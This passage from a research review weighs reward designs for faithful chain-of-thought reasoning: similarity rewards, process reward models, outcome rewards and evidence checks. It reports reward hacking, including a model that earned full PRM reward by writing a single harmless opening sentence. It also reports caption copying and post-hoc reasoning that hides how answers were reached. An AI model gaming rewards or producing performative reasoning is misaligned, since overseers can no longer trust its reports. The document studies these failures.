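
| Rationales used in training | Accuracy | Predictability | Accuracy lost with half the tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.7 | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| Teacher's, ordinary decoding | 75.2 | 10.6 | 12.3 |
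| Teacher's, contrastive decoding | 75.3 | 16.0 | 21.3 |
| The same, plus counterfactual training | 75.4 | 17.9 | 61.0 |

All four students are about equally accurate, but damaging their reasoning affects their accuracy very differently. The one trained on human rationales was barely less accurate when half its reasoning was turned into nonsense. This is good evidence that a model can learn to imitate the style of reference rationales without relying on what it writes to reach its answers, which its accuracy alone would not show.

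This student did follow rationales that pointed clearly to an answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced its own rationales for the test questions with human-written ones, its accuracy rose by 22.8 points, to about 98.5%. This suggests that their conclusion that the student largely ignores its rationales is too strong. It seems to have relied on the question when the rationale didn't help, which is sensible but makes its own rationales a poor guide to how it usually decided.

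The 61-point drop leaves an accuracy of 14.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Random tokens must therefore have disrupted the student in some way beyond removing useful information, perhaps by steering it to wrong options. On CREAK, where the student judges statements true or false, the losses were smaller, but the students ranked in a similar order. The student trained on human rationales lost 2.5 points, and those with counterfactual training lost between 11.2 and 17.4.

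Human rationales produced the least dependence. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the rationales, which supported the right answers less well than those from contrastive decoding. But on CSQA, the teacher's ordinary rationales supported the answers even less well than the human ones, yet the student trained on them was more sensitive to damage than the student trained on human rationales. Something else about human writing must matter too. Perhaps people leave out the steps they find obvious, so the student has to supply them internally.

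With or without counterfactual training, larger students were more accurate, but their rationales predicted their answers less well. This fits what Lanham and colleagues found in much bigger models, and is a reason to expect any benefit from references to shrink as models improve.

### How much of the effect passes through the chain

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured dependence with *causal mediation analysis*, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. A question can affect the answer directly, or indirectly by way of the chain of thought. To separate the two, they made an altered version of each question. "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became a question about Neptune, and the right answer changed from no to yes. They then mixed the parts:

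indirect effect = accuracy(original question, original chain) − accuracy(original question, altered chain)

direct effect = accuracy(original question, original chain) − accuracy(altered question, original chain)

Accuracy here always means agreement with the right answer to the original question. A model that relies on its chain of reasoning will answer that Poseidon and Vulcan are similar when given the reasoning about Neptune, which produces a large indirect effect.

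Results varied widely across the twelve models Paul and colleagues tested. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 points and a direct effect of 1, while GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 21 and a direct effect of 30. In the replies, they found that GPT-4 often recognized the altered steps as wrong and solved the problem correctly anyway. So, as with inserted mistakes, an unchanged answer needn't mean that the model ignored its chain.

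They also suggest that training on human feedback may discourage faithful reasoning. The results for Llama-2-7B support this, since its indirect effect on GSM8K was 27.5 points in the plain version and 1.4 in the chat version. But ChatGPT was also trained on human feedback and scored 57.8 when given reasoning chains written by GPT-4, so feedback can't be the whole explanation.

The length of the reasoning chain may matter more for reference rationales. Between two-step and six-step problems, the indirect effect fell from 65.6 points to 21 for ChatGPT and from 66.9 to 37.5 for Llama-3-70B. A long reference may therefore lead a model to write more without relying more on what it writes. But longer problems are also harder, and the drop could partly reflect that a model that is often wrong has less accuracy to lose.

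FRODO, Paul and colleagues' training method, uses two small models. One writes the chain, and the other reads the question and the chain, then gives an answer. The writer learns through *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred texts more likely than rejected ones. Here the preferred texts are correct chains, and the rejected ones are chains that are irrelevant or lead to a different answer. The reader learns from three losses. The first two, as in SCOTT, train it to give the right answer after the right chain and the wrong answer after the wrong chain. The third trains it to score the right answer clearly higher after the right chain than after the wrong one.

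The table gives accuracy and the indirect effect for T5 models with 3 billion parameters. QuaRel is a set of questions about everyday physics.

| Training | StrategyQA, accuracy | StrategyQA, indirect effect | QuaRel, accuracy | QuaRel, indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 63.1 | 19.4 | 81.3 | 19.4 |
| GPT-3 rationales | 65.1 | 32.2 | 84.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 82.1 | 39.9 | 93.5 | 31.2 |

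Most of the increase in the answer's dependence on the reasoning came from ordinary imitation. On StrategyQA, fine-tuning on rationales added 12.8 points to the indirect effect, and FRODO's special losses added another 7.7. On QuaRel, they added 9.8 and 2 points respectively. These results give some support to the view that references can make reasoning more faithful.

Some of that increase may be shallow. Paul and colleagues noticed that rationales for multiple-choice questions often contain the answer, and that the fine-tuned model learned to copy it. GPT-4 also wrote the chains in this test, so the scores measure how the models use reasoning they are given, which may differ from how they use their own. And because the indirect effect is a fall in accuracy, a more accurate model can show a larger effect, which probably explains part of FRODO's lead on StrategyQA.

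*LIFT* (2025) applies the same idea to single steps. It replaces one step with an unrelated or false statement and scores the step by how much less probable the answer becomes:

score = log p(answer | question, chain) − log p(answer | question, altered chain)

In the lamp problem, suppose the model gives the answer 50 a probability of 0.9 after its full chain, but 0.3 when a different equation replaces "25% of 40 is 10". The step scores log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. If the probability stays at 0.9, the step scores 0. LIFT then fine-tunes the model to raise these scores. Unlike a single score for the whole chain, separate scores for each step show when only the last line is useful.

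### The fine-tuning studies of 2024

At about the same time, two groups studied how fine-tuning affects faithfulness in larger models. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) used the truncation test to find each model's most faithful chains and then trained the model on them. If models could learn faithfulness from examples, this training should have made them more faithful.

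The table shows Llama-3-8B's scores on the truncation test. A higher score means the answer depended more on the chain. AQuA contains algebra problems, LogiQA logic problems, and TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. The margins of error are 0.01 to 0.03.

| Fine-tuning | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 56% |
| Right answers only | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 75% |
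| The model's own chains | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 51% |
| Its most faithful chains | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 55% |

Training on the most faithful chains raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.23 to 0.31. Ley and colleagues report a loss of about 20 points of accuracy, but this is relative to training on answers alone. Accuracy was almost unchanged from before fine-tuning, so the model missed the improvement that answer-only training would have brought.

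In the second row, training on answers without any reasoning produced the highest dependence on reasoning for both algebra and logic, by a wide margin for logic. The chains seem unlikely to have become that much more faithful. This version of the test uses the probability of the final answer, so a change in the model's confidence when its chain is cut short could also raise the score.

By contrast, GPT-3.5's score on the logic problems rose from 0.40 to 0.51 after training on its most faithful chains, with no clear change on the other two sets. Training on unselected chains raised it to 0.49, so most of the gain came from practice at writing chains rather than from selecting faithful ones.

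*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) trained three models on medical, commonsense and mathematics questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly changed on tests that cut off the chain of thought, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler. Llama-3-8B became less faithful after training on the commonsense set and one of the two medical sets. In one example, the trained model repeats in step after step that a patient's eye pain needs immediate attention.

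This result is weak evidence against imitating reference rationales, because the training data that harmed Llama's reasoning contained only questions and answers. Lobo and colleagues included reasoning steps only in the mathematics data. The result also conflicts with the table's algebra and logic results, where training the same model on answers alone raised its score. The effect evidently depends on the task, and perhaps on how each group calculated its scores.

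### When chain and answer drift apart

The more recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which is closer to how similarity rewards work. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They call a response faithful when its chain of thought and its final answer reach the same conclusion, as judged by another language model. *Agreement* is a better name for this here because, as they note, it is weaker than faithfulness to the model's internal process.

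They began with five open models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They told each model to skip its reasoning on five sets of questions, mostly about where objects are. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in 12, by at most 2.25 points. The models did not need their written reasoning for these questions, although they were less certain of their answers without it.

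Next, they began the chain with a false statement, for example that a boat is far from some potted plants when the two are side by side, and let the model continue. Accuracy usually fell. The models that lost the least accuracy were also the ones whose answers most often contradicted their chains. They would reason their way to "far apart" and then answer "next to each other". A correct answer that contradicts the chain is strong evidence that the model took it from the image and not from the chain.

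To see how this happens, Zhao and colleagues trained the original model themselves, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for the right format. Accuracy rose during training, but the reasoning chains and answers increasingly disagreed, even on questions with nothing misleading in them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a similar finding from other researchers that standard reinforcement learning lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy.

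Zhao and colleagues tried to remedy this by adding agreement to the reward, giving credit for a right answer only if the judge model rated the chain as supporting it. This stopped agreement from falling, but it also made the model more likely to accept misleading text.

The remedy failed badly when combined with a second one, which was meant to make the model more robust. The second remedy added a caption or an opening line of reasoning to 40% of the questions in most of the training data. Half of these additions were correct and half were incorrect. On its own, this taught the model to look at the image again and describe it afresh. When the reward also included agreement, training became unstable and the model began copying the added text. Given an image of hummus, chocolates and carrot sticks with a caption that mentioned celery sticks, it wrote one sentence naming celery sticks and gave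 that as its answer.

Zhao and colleagues think that correct captions were responsible. Copying a correct caption is an easy way to earn the full reward, because it produces a right answer and a chain that agrees with it. The copied celery answer agrees with its chain, but the chain doesn't show where the answer came from, so agreement doesn't establish faithfulness. The exact pattern may not repeat, because differences between training runs with different random seeds were sometimes larger than the effects of the data.

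### Dependence without references

Yu and colleagues offer the most useful comparison because they made answers depend more on the reasoning in two ways, one with reference rationales and one without. The 64 worked explanations raised both causal importance (CIR), their refined truncation measure, and *sufficiency*, their score for how well an outside model can answer from the chain alone. Sufficiency ended at about 0.65 with the explanations and below 0.1 without them.

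Outcome rewards alone seldom improved reasoning on tasks where it was poor to begin with. Across the 40 tasks, the rank correlation between scores before and after training was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. A model that begins with vague plans tends to keep writing them, because an outcome reward doesn't favour better ones. Worked explanations help by changing the plans the model starts with.

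The second method needs no explanations. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

r = r_outcome + CIR

To save time, they calculated CIR at only ten points in each chain. In separate runs, they added sufficiency to the outcome reward instead of CIR. Adding either one improved both measures and left accuracy about the same as with the outcome reward alone.

Each reward also improved the other measure, which is important because each measure can be gamed. A model could raise CIR by withholding its answer until the last line, but this wouldn't raise sufficiency, which is tested by showing an outside reader the chain with the answer deleted. A model could raise sufficiency by copying the question into its chain, but the improvement remained when Yu and colleagues repeated the test with any restatement of the question removed.

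Worked explanations raised accuracy on tasks where the model had been weak, but the added rewards had no reliable effect on tasks that the model could hardly do, because the rewards contain no information about how to do those tasks. References can teach a model a procedure it lacks. If the model already has the procedure, a reward can make the model rely on it without any reference.

Papers on other direct methods also report success, with some limits. *CRoS* uses scrambled chains to reward causal dependence, and reports gains in accuracy and faithfulness. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared two training methods on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. GRPO improved faithfulness more than DPO, but its results depended more on model size and it needed more tuning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* found that one method, which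 compares a model's answers on original and altered chains, did no better than ordinary GRPO when the alteration removed a step.

### What follows for similarity rewards

Fine-tuning on rationales doesn't always make a model's answers depend on the reasoning it writes. The effect was large for worked explanations of matrix and sudoku problems, moderate for GPT-3 rationales on StrategyQA, and very small for human rationales on commonsense questions. Difficulty is a plausible reason, since a model with 3 billion parameters can often answer a commonsense question directly but can't easily rotate a matrix several times without writing down the intermediate results. Rewarding similarity to reference rationales would probably produce the same pattern.

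A similarity reward may help less than fine-tuning on good rationales, because in fine-tuning the right answer always follows the right steps. A similarity reward scores the steps, and a separate reward scores the answer. Suppose the reference for the lamp problem says that 25% of 40 is 10 and the total is 50. One response says that 25% of 40 is 12 and the total is 52, and answers 52. Another writes the same steps but answers 50. If an embedding reward gives these steps 0.95 and a right answer earns 1, the first response gets 0.95 and the second gets 1.95. Training would favour the second response, whose answer can't have come from the steps it wrote, over the first, whose wrong answer does follow from its steps.

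Over many problems, this should produce the drift that Zhao and colleagues saw under an outcome reward, and the similarity reward would do nothing to stop it. A check for agreement would catch this response. The audio system from He and colleagues included such a check, which may be one reason its reasoning scored well. The check still wouldn't catch a model that writes the correct steps but takes its answer from memory.

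The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained with outcome rewards are better at mentioning the cues that influenced them than models trained with rewards that evaluate the chain of thought. Similarity rewards belong to the second group, so the finding is a more general reason to doubt that they produce faithful reasoning. However, the survey calls this a narrow measure, and the models it covers probably differ in more than their rewards.

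None of this settles whether the answer depends on the reasoning, because in reinforcement learning, unlike fine-tuning, the model loses some of its reward when a chain leads it to a wrong answer. Anyone with the trained chart model could run the missing experiment inexpensively by replacing half the tokens in its six steps, as Wang and colleagues did, and asking for the answer again. Mendi and Bent went further by training small classifiers, called probes, to detect when a decision first becomes readable in a model's internal activations. If the number 11 were already readable before the chart model wrote its first step, the steps would be post-hoc.

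## Does rewarding correct steps work better than rewarding similar ones?

A similarity reward can favour a false step that resembles the reference over a true one that doesn't. The obvious remedy is to reward correct steps instead. Researchers usually do this with a *process reward model* (PRM), which is trained to judge each step of a solution. An *outcome reward model* is trained to predict only whether the final answer is right.

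### The first comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K's school word problems. They showed annotators a problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. A step could therefore differ from the reference and still count as correct.

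For the results in the table, the 70-billion-parameter model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. "Faulty reasoning" is the percentage of solutions reaching the right answer that contained at least one wrong step.

| Training | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
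| The same | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| The same | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The best earlier error rates were 16.8% for answers and 14.0% for reasoning. Training a model to imitate human solutions produced much sounder reasoning than rewarding outcomes did, with almost the same number of wrong answers. Using a process reward model to choose among the imitation-trained model's solutions then cut the remaining reasoning errors by about two thirds.

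The outcome reward model did nearly as well without any step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier than working out the answer, and warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. The last four rows are too close to rank. The 3.5% figure could be as low as 0.5% if both annotators had to find a mistake, or as high as 6.5% if only one did.

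They also trained a PRM on automatic labels, based on matching the numerical results of intermediate calculations. With it, 15.9% of final answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% with the PRM trained on human labels. This rare direct comparison between matching steps and judging them slightly favours judging, though only on final answers.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder competition problems and far more labels, about 800,000 over 75,000 solutions. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Lightman and colleagues showed them the right answer but not a reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one path.

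The process reward model (PRM) scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Steps rated 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30 give about 0.29, so one bad step sharply lowers the score, whereas it might barely change an embedding similarity. Choosing the highest-scoring solutions solved 78.2% of the test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM's choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

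Lightman and colleagues argued that rewarding steps is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning because it encourages the model to follow a process that people endorse. But they used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A reward model's blind spots start to matter when another model is trained to score well on it.

### How models game a step judge

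Since then, PRMs have become cheaper to train. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes how researchers moved from human labels to estimates based on sampled solutions, and then to labels from judge models, which worked better. Some PRMs now write a justification before each verdict, as in *ScalePRM* (2025).

Results from training with step rewards are mixed. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent trained with them scored 78.73% on one benchmark and 64.84% on another. It outperformed a version trained on outcomes alone, whose reward stopped rising after 200 training steps. But *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the methods it tried (judge models, matching of intermediate values and entropy-based scores) was effective across three model sizes and two datasets.

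In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a PRM's score is the only reward. They first edited existing solutions. Rewording a solution changed its score by only 0.01 to 0.04 on average, so these PRMs avoid one of the main faults of similarity rewards, penalizing valid paraphrases. Inserting a false assumption lowered the score by 0.78 with a Qwen PRM, but by only 0.15 with a Skywork PRM.

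They then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. With a smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, they took the trained model's solutions to a new set of problems and reworded them without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395).

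When the Qwen process reward model (PRM) supplied the reward, the model being trained learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stop. This PRM gives a solution the score of its worst step, and that sentence contains no mistake, so the reward reached 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero.

The Qwen PRM sharply marked down false assumptions, so Tiwari and colleagues go too far in concluding that current PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. Their training test was also severe, since it used a small model, problems that model could hardly solve and no reward for right answers. Still, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes similar failures, in which some models learned to write empty or nonsensical replies that scored highly and others wrote a single step and stopped. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates PRMs as easier to game than outcome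 rewards, but its evidence, that step scores vary more, is indirect. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns against using a PRM as the main reward because it can be gamed.

Some researchers replace the learned judge with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each operation against its declared input and output types. This check is harder to fool, but it cannot catch a wrong value that has the right type.

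A judge can also be less accurate without a reference to compare against. In Wang and colleagues' study of critiques, every judge model they tried was more accurate when it compared the critiques with human ones, by 12% to 59%.

### Faithful to the evidence

A judge can check steps more easily when it has documents to compare them against. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions that need facts from several documents, each annotated with the evidence it requires. A verifier checked whether each reasoning step used only that evidence.

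The result decides which steps learn from the response's advantage A:

- If A is positive, supported steps get A and unsupported steps get αA.
- If A is zero or negative, unsupported steps get A and supported steps get αA.

Training worked best with α = 0, which reinforces only the supported steps of a good response and discourages only the unsupported steps of a bad one. This addresses a weakness of ordinary GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same credit.

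The outcome reward also discourages guessing. If the model answered a share x₀ of questions correctly before training and a share y₀ incorrectly, the reward is y₀ for a right answer, −x₀ for a wrong one, and 0 for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 59.2% of the questions in one test set correctly and 16.3% incorrectly. With those values, answering an answerable question has a positive expected reward only if the model's chance of being right exceeds 0.592 / (0.592 + 0.163), or about 78%.

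During training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while it hardly changed under ordinary GRPO. Across three test sets, the Qwen model gave wrong answers 7.3% of the time, compared with 14.4% for GRPO, and gave right answers about as often as GRPO did. These results required combining the step check with the special outcome reward. With an ordinary outcome reward, the step check lowered the share of right answers from 82.8% to 77.8%.

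Gui and colleagues call a step "faithful" if the evidence supports it, even if the step doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could find the relevant facts in the documents, settle on an answer internally, and then write steps that cite the right documents, and every step would pass. The 82.5% figure also measures what the training rewarded.

One part of their design does test whether the model's decisions depend on the documents, though not whether they depend on the written steps. They removed a necessary document from some questions, so that the right response was to decline to answer. Wrong answers fell, which suggests that the model's decisions came to depend more on whether the evidence was there. Testing whether those decisions also depended on the written steps would require editing the steps.

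### Using a reference without copying it

Other designs still use a reference but compare something narrower than its wording. *StructReward* (2026) requires each step to state a result and matches those results, in order, to the reference's. Each reference result counts only once, so repeating a correct value adds no reward. The paper acknowledges that this measures agreement with the reference, not correctness in general. The reward is stricter than path coverage, which credits words wherever they appear, but it still penalizes valid solutions that take a different route.

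*Genesis* (2026), a system for answering questions about images, rewards both sound reasoning and similarity to a reference. A judge model rates three things from 0 to 1: whether each step follows from the image and earlier steps, whether it aligns with the corresponding reference step, and whether the chain is consistent. The total reward also covers format and the final answer, and the answer has the largest weight.

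With a 32-billion-parameter model and the same training data, this reward beat an outcome reward by 0.05 to 2.24 percentage points on six of seven benchmarks and tied on the other. The comparison doesn't test the three scores separately, so matching the reference may have contributed nothing to the gains. Fine-tuning on the reference chains before reinforcement learning lowered scores on math-heavy benchmarks, which the paper attributes to overly rigid imitation.

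Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, need only a reference answer, not a rationale. The model reads a question p and writes a chain z, and the reward is the log-probability it then gives to the reference answer a\*:

R = log π(a\* | p, z)

In the lamp problem, a chain earns −0.11 if the model then gives the answer 50 a probability of 0.9, and −1.20 if the probability is 0.3. Training compares chains for the same question, so no chain has an advantage if the model would give 50 the same probability whatever it wrote. This reward therefore comes closer than a similarity score to measuring how much the answer depends on the chain. But it doesn't require true steps, since nonsense that ends by stating the answer would also score well.

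Using the logarithm of the probability keeps the reward usable for long answers. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to be a useful reward, but its logarithm is about −44.6.

On mathematics problems, log-probability rewards did at least as well as ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. On long answers, such as proofs, the reasoning chains soon became very short and stayed that way, and the models did only as well as models fine-tuned to answer without a chain. One reason may be that each update both favours helpful chains and makes the reference answer more likely after whatever chain the model wrote. The second effect can teach the model to do without the chain.

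### Right answers by invalid methods

An outcome reward can credit a right answer that the model reached by a shortcut. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* examined eleven models' solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry for right answers that the model had guessed, recalled or searched for at the point where the problem called for a derivation. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of right answers came from such shortcuts. Across all solutions, the rate was 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions.

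These rates are rough because a panel of three judge models missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. The paper treats its rates as lower bounds, but with those error rates the panel would overcount shortcuts if they made up less than about 30% of solutions. A separate experiment supports the general finding. Under the strictest prompt, which included instructions to avoid shortcuts and permission to give up, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of right answers with a proper derivation fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%.

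An outcome reward would reinforce all of these shortcuts, and training on outcomes can also erode valid reasoning, as GRPO did on some of the mazes. But a step judge might also miss many of these shortcuts. In one example, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers, and multiplied candidates until one set matched. The paper counts this as a shortcut because the problem called for number theory, but each step may be true.

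The chain also seems to be a faithful account of what the model did, even though the method is bad. If the reference contained the intended derivation, a similarity reward would give this chain a lower score and train the model to write the derivation, whether or not it still found the primes by searching.

### Two solutions to the lamp problem

The differences between these rewards are easiest to see on the shop that sold 40 lamps in May and 25% more in June. Suppose the reference is "25% of 40 is 10. 40 plus 10 is 50." Two invented chains both end with the answer 50:

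- **Unusual method:** "25% more means multiplying by 5/4. 5 times 40 is 200. 200 divided by 4 is 50."
- **False step:** "25% of 40 is 12. 40 plus 10 is 50."

| Reward | Unusual method | False step | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.37 | 0.90 | False step |
| Reference results matched | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Neither |
| Reliable PRM | High | Low | Unusual method |
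| Only uses the given evidence | Passes | Probably passes | Probably neither |
| Judge with three scores, as in *Genesis* | 0.77 | 0.63 | Unusual method |
| Probability of the reference answer | Near 1 | Near 1 | Neither, or nearly so |

Word overlap ranks the chains in the wrong order, and an embedding reward probably would too. Matching results gives a tie because each chain contains the 50 but not the reference's first result, 10. The evidence check may pass the false step, which uses only figures from the question, because it tests which evidence a step uses, not whether its arithmetic is right.

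The *Genesis* row assumes scores of 1, 0.3 and 1 for the unusual method and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5 for the false step, with equal weights. If alignment with the reference had more than about 45% of the weight, the chain with the false step would score higher. Only a reliable step judge scores the sound chain clearly higher without depending on a choice of weights. That is a good reason to use one if it stays reliable during training.

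### When every step is right

Correct steps don't guarantee faithfulness, because the model may not need them to reach its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on easier questions, researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal state long before it appeared in the written reasoning. On harder questions, the answer emerged in both at about the same time.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) measured how much each step affects the answer. In Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, about 35% of steps had almost no effect. Across the models it tested, most such steps were intermediate calculations, the kind of step a judge can most easily check and reward. However, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that 74% to 88% of the steps written by OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary on five of six tasks, compared with under 18% for most general-purpose models.

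To overcome the limits of text-only rewards, Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, trained a small reward model that takes the main model's attention patterns and hidden states as input. Adding it to existing methods raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by an average of 2.88 percentage points. But it was trained mainly to rank solutions with right answers above those with wrong ones, so it rewards internal patterns associated with correct answers, whether or not those patterns match the written reasoning.

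In an example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was asked which of five runners had the greatest average speed. At its first step, it gave its eventual answer, Evelyn, a probability of 0.97. It then wrote ten more steps calculating the speeds, all of them correct, and the probability never moved by more than 0.03. A perfect step judge would give those calculations full marks, although the model had settled on Evelyn before writing them. Changing one of the speeds in the chain would show whether the calculations could still have altered the answer.

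In another case from the same paper, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right option a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 steps, while its written calculation came to 0.5 metres per second instead of 1.58. A step judge would catch that mistake, but as with the miscalculated triangle, a correct calculation wouldn't show that the model used it to choose its answer.
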